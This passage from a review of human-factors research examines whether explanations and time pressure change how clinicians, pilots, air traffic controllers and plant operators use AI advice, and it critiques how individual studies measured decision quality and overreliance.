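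Even when the advice is good, an explanation may add little. In another experiment that Ud Din and colleagues describe, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction. The last increase was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons went through the three conditions in that order, so practice may account for some of the gain from the prediction.

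*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also found that AI advice helped a great deal, but that explaining the individual prediction made no visible difference. Its 121 participants saw the advice with either information about the AI's general performance, the factors behind its prediction or example cases. All three groups detected between 60% and 62% of infections, compared with 10% when participants used a standard clinical scoring rule.

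Some other formats look more promising. Ud Din and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% in an experiment where clinicians saw example cases. They also describe positive effects on safety from designs that show contrasting explanations or deliberately slow clinicians down. These formats may work because they make clinicians compare possibilities instead of glancing at a highlighted area. But comparing takes time, so they could also be the first to fail under a deadline.

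### Did emergency physicians ignore the AI?

Ud Din and colleagues warn against relying on these experiments, citing one study from an emergency department. They write that physicians "did not alter their diagnoses" when an AI marked likely pneumonia on chest X-rays during real work. If this is correct, it would suggest that doctors treating real patients disregard AI advice that comes with explanations.

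In *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia*, Carlile, Hurt and colleagues (2020) surveyed physicians at two California emergency departments early in the pandemic. The AI coloured each X-ray to show where pneumonia was likely. The researchers asked physicians how easy it was to use and whether it had contributed to their decisions, and collected 202 responses about individual X-rays. They did not compare the physicians' diagnoses with and without the AI, so the study does not show whether it improved them.

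In 41 responses, or 20%, physicians said the AI had contributed to a decision. They said it had contributed to the final diagnosis in six responses, the choice of tests in 11 and the treatment plan in 12. Several physicians reported ordering COVID-19 tests because of the AI and finding infected patients they might have missed. The survey shows that some physicians believed the AI had affected their diagnoses, but it can't show whether they were right.

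The other 80% of responses don't show that physicians ignored useful advice, either, because a physician has no reason to change a correct diagnosis when the AI agrees with it. The coloured image also took an average of four minutes to appear, so in an urgent case a physician may have had to act before seeing it.

*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* uses a design that can separate these possibilities. Emergency physicians in Türkiye judged chest X-rays for a collapsed lung before and after seeing an AI's interpretation, and also said whether they would order a CT scan. The researchers could count the diagnoses that physicians missed at first but made with the AI's help. The AI changed which patients physicians would send for CT more than it reduced the number of scans. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the scans went to the patients who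 needed them.

### Deadlines and doctors' own first answers

The table compares the main experiments. A dash means that time pressure wasn't part of the design.

| Experiment | Time limit | Explanation varied? | Wrong advice included? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laxar and colleagues | 4 hours for 59 patients | Yes | Accuracy not assessed | No significant difference in weight on advice |
| Nagendran and colleagues | – | Yes | No agreed right dose | Similar changes in dose with and without an explanation |
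| Festor and colleagues | None | No, always shown | Yes, for 2 of 6 patients | Doctors stopped 83% of unsafe and 29% of safe advice |
| *Stuck on Suggestions* | 10 seconds or none | No, always shown | Yes, a real model's errors | AI reduced average error; reliance rose under time pressure |
| Jabbour and colleagues | – | Yes | Yes, biased predictions | Biased AI lowered accuracy by 11.3 points; explanations did not prevent this |

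None of these experiments varied both the explanation and the time limit, so they can't show whether a deadline changes how useful an explanation is to a clinician. The vehicle experiments did vary both, but their participants had no professional knowledge to rely on.

The doctors in Vienna and in the mock ward gave their own answers before they saw the advice, and the pathology experts had judged every image at least two weeks earlier. But an emergency doctor may see the recommendation before seeing the patient. The doctor would probably still notice a tenfold overdose, but might miss a dose that is reasonable for most patients and dangerous for this one, because finding that out would take time with the patient.

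## Simulator studies with pilots and air traffic controllers

Most of the clinicians in these experiments judged cases that stayed the same while they thought. In a flight simulator the aircraft keeps moving, so a pilot who stops to check advice uses up fuel, height or distance. Researchers can also safely give pilots bad advice and see how the flight ends.

### Describing the problem or prescribing the response

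Ice changes how an aircraft flies, and pilots may have to respond before they know how serious it is. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested two kinds of display to help them. Their 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display, which shows the aircraft's condition, such as ice on the tail, and nine had a command display, which shows what action to take, such as changing the flap setting. The aid stood in for a "smart icing system" like the one that Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) were developing, which measures how ice is affecting the aircraft's performance and control.

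Pilots with either display handled the ice better than pilots without one when the aid was accurate, and worse when it was inaccurate. The harm was particularly large with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. A pilot who reads a wrong description still has to choose a response, and may notice that the description doesn't fit how the aircraft is handling, whereas a pilot who follows a wrong command skips that choice. In unfamiliar conditions, pilots probably know too little to tell that the aid is wrong, like the people who classified the hardest biographies.

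Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be preferable unless the aid is perfectly reliable. That follows if both displays help equally when the aid is right, because the status display then does less harm whenever it is wrong. But suppose that a command display leads to two more good responses per hundred than a status display when the aid is right, and 20 fewer when it is wrong. If the aid is right in a share *p* of cases, the command display is better overall when

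2 × *p* > 20 × (1 − *p*)

so the aid has to be right more than about 91% of the time. Commands may be worth the risk when pilots have no time to interpret a description, as with the collision-avoidance commands already in use on airliners.

No group saw both displays together. A description beside a command would explain the command and might help pilots reject a wrong one, but this experiment didn't test that.

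### A planner that was never wrong

The experiment with NASA's diversion planner did vary the explanation. Sadler and colleagues asked 12 airline pilots to act as ground dispatchers and find landing sites for six aircraft at a time, under time pressure. Each pilot worked through six scenarios. In two, the planner showed only a recommended runway, in two it added the chance of landing on the first attempt, and in two it also gave the reasons for that figure. The best runway offered a chance of between 80% and 100% for three of the six aircraft, and between 40% and 65% for the other three.

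Average trust was lowest when pilots saw only the recommendation and highest when they also saw the reasons. Pilots checked less when they saw more than the recommendation, opening the weather reports or approach charts for 28% to 44% of aircraft, compared with 62% to 65% when they saw only the recommendation. The table shows how often they looked into other airports.

| Aircraft | Recommendation only | With chance of landing | With chance and reasons |
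|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| High risk | 73% | 76% | 78% |

The percentage seems to have changed what pilots did, while the reasons added almost nothing. Pilots often moved on to the next aircraft when they saw a high chance of landing, and usually looked for a better option when they saw a low one. That is a sensible way to divide attention among six aircraft if the percentages are right. It also fits Chen and colleagues' suggestion that people who are short of time may not need the reasons. However, all the scenarios were time-pressured, so the experiment can't show whether pilots would have used the reasons more with more time.

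It also can't show whether the explanations improved decisions. The planner always recommended its own best option, so a pilot with good grounds for trusting it would have scored the same as one who had stopped paying attention. The abstract reports that agreement rose with transparency, but the effect was not statistically significant (p > .10). Agreement was already between 73% and 95%, which left little room for it to rise.

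Less checking would matter if the planner were sometimes wrong. Suppose it had the wrong weather for five aircraft in every hundred, and pilots noticed only if they opened the weather report. They would miss about 1.9 of these mistakes if they checked 63% of aircraft, and about 3.2 if they checked 37%. To find out whether the time saved was worth one or two extra bad diversions per hundred aircraft, a researcher would have to measure both.

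*An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust* (Ho, Koltai and Johnson, 2014) describes an earlier study that came closer to measuring decision quality by comparing the planner with other decision aids. Pilots generally made quicker and better decisions with the planner when the weather was very poor, although they said they preferred having it in every scenario. Many chose long runways over shorter ones with better weather and winds, and those who chose poorly for this reason tended to crash fatally in the simulator. The researchers thought these pilots might have chosen differently if they had known the risk. Sadler and colleagues later showed pilots the risk, but measured whether they agreed with the planner, not how the landings turned out.

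### Checking before the emergency

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested pilots with a recommendation that had a hidden flaw. The 32 professional pilots each flew a simulated Airbus A320 with a tablet showing a table of nearby airports and details such as runway, weather and fuel remaining on arrival. Eight pilots had only this table. Another eight also got up to three recommended airports once an emergency began, with yellow and red marks showing which criteria an airport barely met or failed to meet. A third group of eight got no recommendations but saw the marks throughout the flight, which the researchers call continuous support. The last eight had continuous support during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

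In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but didn't account for the many other Hamburg flights that would also divert there. The researchers counted the pilots who chose Hanover without thinking about the traffic. This standard didn't depend on the system's advice, because four other pilots had raised the traffic problem unprompted when they discussed the scenario beforehand.

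The table shows these results next to the decision times from another scenario, in which an engine failed soon after take-off.

| Support | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Average time saved after engine failure |
|---|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 | – |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

Only the group with recommendations alone overlooked the traffic significantly more often than the group with just the table (p = .02). Continuous support may have protected pilots from the bad recommendation, since only three of the eight pilots given both kinds of help overlooked the traffic, compared with six of those given recommendations alone. But with such small groups, this difference could easily be due to chance (p = .31 by Fisher's exact test).

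The coloured marks may have misled some pilots even without a recommendation. The runways in Berlin were slightly wet, and the system marked this in red. The eight pilots without the marks hardly mentioned the wet runways, and seven chose Berlin. Many pilots with the marks found them hard to ignore, although they judged the wetness unimportant. One said, "To me, red is always intuitively, it doesn't look so good", and considered Hanover partly for that reason. The red mark pointed to a real condition and was about as quick to read as an explanation can be, but it drew attention to a minor problem in Berlin and away from a serious one at another airport.

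Pilots weren't in a hurry when they made this mistake, since the closure was the least urgent of the three scenarios. In the most urgent one, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. The system recommended Casablanca, and the researchers expected pilots to object because the four pilots they had consulted would have flown to Faro or back to Tenerife. Yet 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight without AI support. Nearly everyone would have made this choice anyway, so we can't tell from this scenario whether urgency makes pilots more likely to accept bad advice.

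Pilots with both continuous support and recommendations decided 82 seconds faster, on average, than those with recommendations alone, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = .073). Many of them had already settled on Casablanca during normal flight in case something urgent happened, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan. Pilots who hadn't prepared had to check the recommendation first. This suggests that continuous support can save time by letting a pilot do much of the checking before the deadline starts.

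This works only if the emergency resembles the one the pilot has prepared for. After the engine failure, pilots spent several minutes dealing with the engine, and by then the aircraft had moved and they had to find their bearings again. When Hamburg closed, they had mostly prepared for a quick landing nearby but needed a convenient airport close to their destination.

### Alerts and a chatbot

*A Pilot Study* (Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) used crashes as the outcome. The researchers recruited 23 pilots to fly a fully loaded light aircraft, in a simulator, out of Telluride, a mountain airport in Colorado, in extreme heat. In the first scenario, the engine had partly failed. The only sign was an engine speed of 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650, and the right decision was to abandon the take-off. In the second, the engine worked, but the wind favoured a runway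 that led into a canyon, and the correct flap setting was the opposite of what most pilots learn in training aircraft.

Some pilots could ask questions of a chatbot that used the language model Claude 3 Opus and could search aircraft manuals and other aviation material. The others had LISA, a system that monitored the flight and gave short alerts without being asked. In the first scenario, every pilot with the chatbot took off and crashed, while 80% of those with LISA avoided the accident. In the second, 36% of pilots with the chatbot and all of those with LISA climbed to a safe height.

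The chatbot contributed to two of the crashes by giving pilots the wrong flap setting. In the second scenario, nine of the 11 pilots who had the chatbot didn't use it, including at least five of the seven who failed, so it can't account for most of the other crashes there. Most of the pilots who failed seem to have lacked a warning, and a chatbot that only answers questions can't warn a pilot who doesn't know there is a problem.

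The experiment had no unaided group, so it can't show whether the chatbot made pilots safer or less safe than they would have been alone. The nine pilots who ignored the chatbot are a poor substitute, since they had just crashed with it in the first scenario. The sample is small, but the gap between the two systems is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The cause of the gap is less clear, because the systems' advice differed in content as well as form. LISA received live data from the simulator, including the engine speed, whereas the chatbot began with only a description of the aircraft and the planned route. LISA also drew on reports of past accidents, and the scenarios recreated past accidents. The experiment didn't test explanations.

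Claude 3 Opus dates from early 2024 and is now outdated. A current model would probably be less likely to get the flap setting wrong, but pilots would still have to think to ask it. LISA's alerts also need a harder test, because many were commands, such as reminders to set the flaps, and the icing experiment suggests that wrong commands can leave pilots worse off than having no aid.

The pilots' ratings of the chatbot's helpfulness mostly followed how well they had flown. Some who gave it 3 or 4 out of 5 later explained that they had hardly used it or hadn't wanted to offend the researchers.

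*Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (2026) describes a trial in which 24 pilots at the US Air Force's test pilot school flew a real Learjet through two emergency scenarios, one with an AI assistant and one without. The assistant searches checklists and manuals and returns guidance within seconds. The researchers measured workload, decision-making and how well pilots diagnosed system failures that were hard to interpret. They were still analysing the results when Stanford described the trial. Because every pilot flew both with and without the assistant, the results should show whether a question-answering assistant is better than none, which Arnold and colleagues couldn't establish.

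### Trust and use when there is too much to do

Pilots may also use an aid because they are busy, whatever they think of it. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) studied this in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*. In their study, 17 US Army aviators managed four computer tasks at once: tracking a target, monitoring systems, managing resources and handling communications. They could hand any task to an automated system at any time, and the system prompted them to do so when their performance dropped. The automation did the task itself rather than just giving advice. The researchers measured reliance as the share of time the automation was switched on.

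Aviators who used the automation more scored higher, by an average of 1.06 points for each additional 10% of the time they used it (p < .001). But they didn't rate their workload as any lower, perhaps because they kept watching the automation while it worked. The aviators chose when to use it, so part of the association may have other causes. Someone who was coping well, for instance, might have had more attention to spare for deciding what to hand over.

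Neither the aviators' general tendency to trust automation nor their trust ratings after each trial predicted how much they used it, though with only 17 people, the study could have missed a modest relationship. Use did depend on the situation. Aviators were more likely to follow a prompt when their workload was higher, and they more often handed over the tracking and resource tasks on their own initiative.

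They also used the automation about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable. Each trial lasted only five minutes, so they may not have had time to notice the difference. These results suggest that busy operators accept help without regard to its quality. If so, designers can't count on them to stop using a poor aid when its mistakes are hardest to catch.

### Advice in the controller's own style

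Pilots in the diversion experiments were looking for the best airport, but air traffic controllers often have several good options. If two aircraft are converging, a controller can turn either one left or right, early or late, and leave a larger or smaller gap. Controllers have their own habits, and even a safe proposal may make a controller stop and think if it goes against those habits. Researchers have therefore tried matching the advice to the individual controller, which they call strategic conformance.

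*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, describes an earlier project in which 16 controllers were given replays of their own past solutions as advice, without knowing it. They accepted these replays more often than other solutions and responded to them faster. The researchers then tested this kind of matching together with transparency in the MAHALO project. They had 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden solve 36 conflicts by hand, and a few weeks later gave them advice on similar conflicts from one of three models. One imitated the individual controller, one imitated the group, and one searched for the best solution by fixed criteria.

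The display also had three levels of transparency. The lowest showed only the proposed heading. The middle one added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds, and the highest added a written explanation, including how far apart the aircraft would pass. After excluding two controllers with faulty data, the researchers found no main effect of transparency on any measure. Responses tended to be less favourable with more transparency, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

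In one of the four combinations of country and scenario, the effect of transparency on agreement depended on which model produced the advice (p = .011). As the display became more transparent, controllers agreed more with the group model's advice and less with the personal and optimised advice. This evidence is thin because the researchers tested for such an interaction in four measures across four combinations, and about one of those 16 tests would be significant by chance.

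A more plausible pattern appears when controllers are divided by the gap they prefer to leave between aircraft. With the written explanation, those whose preferred gap was close to the one proposed by the optimised model tended to accept its advice. In one Italian scenario, their median change to the proposed gap was zero, compared with 2.57 nautical miles for the other controllers. The explanation apparently helped controllers see whether the advice matched what they wanted, making some more likely to accept it and others less likely. This could explain why there was no overall effect. Westin and colleagues conclude that the aim of transparency should be understanding rather than acceptance.

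Matching the advice to each controller had mixed results. In both Swedish scenarios, controllers agreed more with the personal advice than with one of the other two kinds, but in one Italian scenario they preferred the optimised advice. The personal models may not have reflected individual controllers well. The researchers had too little data to train the models properly, so they built them from patterns in how each controller had solved the same conflict six times, and most controllers hadn't solved it the same way each time.

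A perfectly matched aid can't correct an operator's mistakes, because it always proposes what the operator would have done. For example, a planner matched to the pilots who preferred long runways in bad weather would have recommended those runways, and the pilots would have agreed with it more often but still crashed. Matching makes more sense when several solutions are equally safe and the main benefit is speed. In one Swedish scenario, controllers responded faster to personal advice than to group advice. But MAHALO measured whether controllers accepted advice and how they changed it, not whether their final solutions were safer or more efficient.

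### Heatmaps for controllers

The ARTIMATION project compared types of explanation more directly. Hurter, Degas and colleagues, in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, showed 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students a 45-second video of traffic containing a conflict, followed by an algorithm's solution. One display showed only the solution. A second added a heatmap, with green areas where each aircraft could safely fly and red areas where it would come into conflict. A third presented the solution as a storyboard, with alternatives and the last moment to act. Participants looked at the display for 30 to 60 seconds and then drew the solution they wanted.

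Participants rated the plain display as more acceptable than either the heatmap (p = .033) or the storyboard (p < .001), and trust did not differ significantly among the three. In interviews, all 11 experts preferred the plain display, partly because it let them decide more quickly. However, participants rated their own performance, so these results don't show which display led to the best solutions. The heatmap may still have helped controllers catch bad advice, because it showed where else an aircraft could go, which they could compare with the proposed route. The fixed viewing time also gave everyone at least half a minute, so the experiment couldn't test whether the heatmap would slow controllers down in a real emergency.

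The researchers also recorded brain activity. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) compares workload with the plain display and with the heatmap, using the same type of measure as the experiment with blurred images. Measured workload was lower with the heatmap (p = .034). The difference was about the same for experts and students, whose overall workload did not differ significantly.

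So the experts preferred the display that made them work harder, at least by this measure. This might be because the plain display looked more like the tools they already used. The two papers' findings also seem to conflict on how willing the same 21 participants were to use the tool. Cartocci and colleagues report that they were more willing with the heatmap (p = .048), while Hurter and colleagues report the opposite from the same two questions. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, neither result is a good reason to choose one display over the other.

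Lower workload isn't necessarily an improvement. The heatmap may have reduced the controllers' work by marking the safe routes, leaving them more attention for other aircraft. Or they may have stopped looking for their own solutions, as some of the NASA planner's users stopped opening the weather reports. Scoring the solutions controllers drew after seeing each display, including some cases where the algorithm was wrong, would help distinguish these possibilities.

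## Simulator studies in process control rooms

In a nuclear power station or a chemical plant, one fault can set off many alarms. If the cooling fails, temperature rises and then pressure does, and most of the alarms that follow signal effects of the original problem. The operator has to find the fault and choose a response while keeping the plant within safe limits. Automation may have been running the plant for hours, so the operator may also have to work out what it has been doing. *Identifying NPP operator stressors using grounded theory* cites research in which sustained time pressure affected nuclear operators' diagnosis and monitoring.

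Process plant simulators record whether the pressure recovered or the reactor overheated, so researchers can judge operators' decisions by what happened to the simulated plant, without an expert panel.

### Showing nuclear crews what the automation is doing

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested automation transparency in three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. In the first two, crews ran the plant with small automatic systems, each controlling or protecting one component. The more transparent version showed each system's activity next to its component. It also had further displays for detail, and visual or spoken messages about what the automation was doing.

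In the third experiment, the automation carried out whole procedures during a cold start of the plant, while the crew watched and stepped in when the automation was interrupted. With low transparency, crews had to infer the plant's state from its readings. With high transparency, they also had two displays showing the current step, alerts, and past and upcoming actions.

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reports the direction of each effect, though not its size.

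| Measure | Component automation (experiments 1 and 2) | Procedure automation (experiment 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Response to upsets | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Noticing abnormal readings | Better | Worse |
| Reaching goals, such as completing a start-up | Better | No difference |
| Situation awareness | Better in experiment 2 only | No difference |
| Rated workload | Lower | No difference |

Crews in the third experiment also checked system information less often when they had the extra displays. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) suggests that showing operators how automation works can overload them and distract them from their core tasks. Distraction seems the more likely problem here, because crews didn't rate their workload higher. The extra displays were separate from the plant displays, so a crew member reading a list of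 automated steps wasn't looking at the plant. In the first two experiments, some of the information was beside the component, where operators could compare the two at a glance, as people could with the graphs and the map in the uninhabited-vehicle task.

But the automation, the crew's job and the displays all changed between the second and third experiments, so any of them could explain the different results. Repeating the third experiment with the automated steps shown on the plant displays would help separate these explanations.

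The content of the messages may also have mattered. In the second experiment, situation awareness scores were higher when the messages gave the cause of an equipment failure as well as what had failed. The scores came from a questionnaire, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which asks people how demanding a situation was, how much attention they had for it and how well they understood it. The review suggests that SART may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself, so the faster responses and better detection are stronger evidence that transparency helped.

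Existing theory doesn't predict these results well. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed tests of Chen's three-level model of transparency and found that performance only sometimes improved with each added level. Effects on workload and situation awareness were mostly weak or inconsistent. In a reply to another researcher's comments, Jamieson and Skraaning write that human-factors models have been of little use for predicting performance in twenty years of realistic process-control simulations.

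The three nuclear experiments tested transparency, but not of advice. Procedure automation keeps acting while the operator reads about it, whereas an adviser waits for the operator to accept or reject its recommendation, so the third experiment shows more about supervising automation than about explaining a recommendation.

*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of advice for nuclear operators, in which 32 graduate students used a system that helped them identify the right procedure for a fault. The system cut both errors and decision time by 25%. The experiment doesn't show whether explaining the advice would have helped further.

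### Three upsets at a formaldehyde plant

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, had 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, run a simulated formaldehyde plant. Each of four groups had one more kind of support than the last. Group 1 had paper procedures and no alarm filtering. Group 2 had a system that filtered out non-critical alarms, and group 3 also had its procedures on screen. Group 4 also had an AI that detected faults early, described their likely consequences and gave a shortened list of recovery steps for the current situation. It could also suggest an exact control setting.

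Participants each faced three upsets. In the first, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and they had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, and they had to switch to a slow backup while limiting the pump's power. In the third, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms. Only a worker in the plant could repair the fault, so participants had to keep the reactor from overheating until the test ended after 18 minutes.

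For the first two upsets, the researchers measured recovery time from the start of the fault until the low-pressure alarm cleared. They also ranked the consequences from a safe plant to an implosion. In the alarm flood, participants failed if the reactor's highest temperature alarm went off.

People with the AI reacted faster, recovered faster and had fewer alarms than group 3 in the first two upsets. The consequences were also less severe in the second upset (p = .004), but the share of people who failed did not differ significantly in either. Nearly everyone in every group succeeded in the first upset, so the AI could save time but prevent few failures. In the alarm flood, the only significant difference was that people with the AI acknowledged more alarms.

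The researchers also estimated each group's chance of success with two statistical models.

| Group | Second upset, Bayesian network | Second upset, logistic regression | Alarm flood, Bayesian network | Alarm flood, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no added support | 69% | 79% | 22% | 31% |
| 2: filtered alarms | 87% | 84% | 52% | 38% |
| 3: and on-screen procedures | 86% | 87% | 36% | 43% |
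| 4: and AI | 91% | 89% | 31% | 45% |

For the alarm flood, the network puts group 2 well ahead, while the regression puts group 4 slightly ahead. The regression appears to treat the group number as a quantity with a single coefficient, which pushes its estimates towards steady improvement from group 1 to group 4, even if group 2 did best. The network can estimate each group separately, so its estimates are probably more reliable.

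Amazu and colleagues suggest that familiar paper procedures may work better than newer tools in very complex situations, but failure rates in the flood did not differ significantly between groups 2 and 3 (p = .555) or between groups 3 and 4 (p = .176). The evidence for filtering alarms is better, since group 2 failed significantly less often than group 1 (p = .034). Filtering reduces the amount the operator has to read, while an AI panel adds to it.

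The AI may also have been less useful in the flood because nobody in the control room could repair the fault, however early they knew about it. Its suggested settings also changed as conditions in the plant changed. Abbas and colleagues say that the AI needs to account for how long people take to act, because a setting that is right when an operator reads it may be out of date by the time they enter it. Stopping to read an explanation first would make this problem worse.

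None of these comparisons isolates the effect of explanation. Unlike group 3, group 4 had an early warning, a description of the problem, a shorter procedure and suggested settings. A fifth group with the same steps and settings as group 4 but no description of the problem would show whether the explanation contributed anything.

### Awareness, workload and bodily signals

Abbas and colleagues studied 47 people who had on-screen procedures, comparing those who also had the AI with those who didn't. These are evidently groups 3 and 4 of the same experiment, since both papers use the same published dataset. The second paper therefore doesn't independently confirm the first. The second paper also averages each person's results over the three upsets, which hides the difference between the simpler faults and the alarm flood.

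Participants rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, which covers mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and their own performance. The researchers measured situation awareness with the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) and a think-aloud method that covered monitoring, planning and intervention. A smartwatch recorded pulse, skin temperature and skin conductance, which rises with sweating, and a pair of glasses tracked eye movements.

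People with the AI rated their workload lower and scored lower on situation awareness. They opened fewer of the plant's displays and, during critical alarms, looked more at the AI's suggestions than at the procedures. Following a short list of steps may have spared them the work of understanding the plant.

However, the paper reports these results inconsistently. The results and discussion sections report lower situation awareness with the AI, but the conclusion reports an increase. The results section also reports better overall performance without the AI, while the discussion reports better performance with it. Recovery and consequences, which are closer to decision quality, were about the same for both groups.

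"Overall performance" is a doubtful measure. For the first two upsets, Amazu and colleagues describe it as a ranking by recovery time, with the fastest quarter of participants rated "optimal", the next quarter "good" and the rest "poor". About half of the participants would therefore be rated "poor" even if every plant stayed safe.

The bodily signals also conflict. People with the AI had a slower pulse and smaller pupils, which suggests less effort or stress, but their skin conductance was higher, which usually suggests more arousal. Abbas and colleagues mention the slower pulse in their conclusion as a possible sign of less stress, but they don't mention the skin conductance there. People with the AI also kept their eyes on one point for longer, which might reflect concentration, interest or confusion.

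*Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure* describes a simulated nuclear experiment that combines several workload questionnaires with a second task and bodily measurements, so researchers can check whether these measures agree. A researcher who recorded only one of them could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about workload.

### When the AI is right by definition

Abbas and colleagues also scored the people who had the AI by how far their control settings departed from its suggestions. They treated the suggestions as optimal, so any departure counted as an error. Suppose the AI suggests a cooling flow of 60 when 70 would be safer. An operator who enters 70 would score worse than one who enters 60. Operator A from the earlier example, who accepts everything, would get a perfect score, and operator B's 12 correct overrides would all count as errors. This score can't reveal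 overreliance, because no advice counts as wrong.

The researchers support their assumption by noting that larger departures from the suggestions went with worse consequences. But this pattern would probably appear even if the suggestions were only fairly good. Someone losing control of the plant will tend to be far from any sensible setting, and someone who follows every suggestion a little late will also appear to disagree with the AI.

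The AI's training doesn't guarantee that it suggests the best action. It learned to keep the plant's readings close to their target values, which may not be the safest priority in an emergency. Its designers also added a sensible check that would be unnecessary if the suggestions were always optimal. If a suggested setting falls outside a reasonable range set by a second model, the operator sees only the range.

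The researchers also measure what they call accuracy by comparing people's settings with the middle of the range in the written procedure. This measure doesn't depend on the AI, but it also doesn't adapt to the state of the plant. The outcome in the tank or reactor is a better standard than either measure, and it allows a fair comparison with people who had no AI.

Treating the AI as optimal also makes checking look like a waste of time. Abbas and colleagues compare two participants. One checked the AI's steps against the on-screen procedures, and the other relied on the AI's steps and settings. The one who checked took longer to recover and had more alarms and worse consequences. Two people are far too few to show that checking caused this. A fair test would include some faulty suggestions, so that checking could prevent failures as well as take time.

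### Predicting who will fail

Amazu and colleagues tested whether they could predict failures from the plant's ordinary logs, without asking operators to wear sensors. Their Bayesian network correctly classified 89.5% of outcomes and identified 78% of failures. The number of alarms was the most informative variable, followed by the process upset that the person faced.

This is less impressive than it looks, because by the network's estimates, someone who predicted success in the first two upsets and failure in every alarm flood would be right about 82% of the time without knowing anything about the operator. The alarm count also covers the whole upset, so it includes alarms that went off because the operator was already failing. In the flood, failure is defined as reaching the highest temperature alarm. A supervisor would need a prediction from the first few minutes, while there was still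 time to help.

Abbas and colleagues trained a different model on the logs as a sequence over time, which is closer to what a supervisor would need. They report 95.8% accuracy in the alarm flood and say the model could forecast failures well in advance. If so, a control room could use it to decide when to simplify the display or call for a second operator.

When Amazu and colleagues added questionnaire responses to their regression, they found that participants who reported better situation awareness and lower workload were less likely to fail. But participants filled in the workload questionnaire after each upset, and it included a question about how well they had performed. Participants who had just overheated a reactor may have rated the task as harder for that reason.

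Reaction time, measured from the start of the fault until the operator took manual control, did not help either model predict failure. The AI had made operators react much faster in the first two upsets, so it would have looked like a clear success if reaction time had been the only measure.

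## What operators say about explanations compared with what they decide

The people who ran the formaldehyde plant rated their workload just after handling an upset. Interviewers often ask more hypothetical questions, such as whether people would want explanations from a system they have never used. These answers may show whether anyone would read an explanation, but they can't show whether it would improve decisions.

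### No time to ask why

Machines that record the heart's electrical activity have long printed a suggested diagnosis beside the trace. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* (Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 23 UK clinicians about these read-outs and future AI. Most didn't trust the read-outs, and some had learned during training to ignore them. One junior doctor recalled being terrified when a machine reported a heart attack that the doctor couldn't see in the trace.

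Most of the clinicians said they wouldn't need to know how a future system reached its answer, as long as it was accurate. They also said that in an emergency there is no time to reason about a computer's output. One emergency doctor wanted to know less because the department was already overwhelmed. A few wanted explanations, partly to learn where an algorithm was weak.

The researchers were developing an explainable algorithm and showed its output during the interviews. Interviewees would therefore have felt some pressure to be polite and say that explanations matter, which makes their indifference more believable. But they were imagining an accurate system, where explanations would reveal few errors. It's harder to infer what they would want from a system that is wrong one time in ten.

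Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 intensive care doctors and nurses in Australia for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*. Six said the need for an explanation depended on how complex the patient or the decision was. For example, a prediction that a patient will soon need a different bed needs less explaining than a diagnosis of pneumonia. Two said junior staff needed explanations more. Six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations.

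The researchers also showed the clinicians two patients whose deterioration an algorithm had correctly predicted. For each patient, two explanation methods gave different accounts of the same prediction. For one patient, the first method's main factor was the vital sign that later triggered the ward's alarm, and the second method missed it. The disagreement didn't worry most clinicians, who saw an alert as a reason to go and assess the patient. That is sensible if they have time. But both alerts were correct, so nobody had to use an explanation to recognise a false alert.

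Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new and less as clinicians get used to it. This is plausible, but their interviewees had never used AI-driven decision support at work, so they couldn't observe this change.

### What controllers want reasons for

Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025), in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, asked eight air traffic controllers to imagine a busy sector in which an AI detects a conflict and proposes a solution, then went through 11 purposes an explanation might serve. All eight wanted an explanation for writing reports, and seven wanted one for justifying a decision to a supervisor. Six wanted one for learning from the AI, or for finding out why it had treated two similar conflicts differently.

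When the controllers ranked the 11 purposes by importance, safety came first and reports and supervisors came last, though with only eight people the differences weren't statistically significant. So they most wanted explanations for work that mostly happens after the conflict is over. That could make an explanation worth having even if it never improved a decision.

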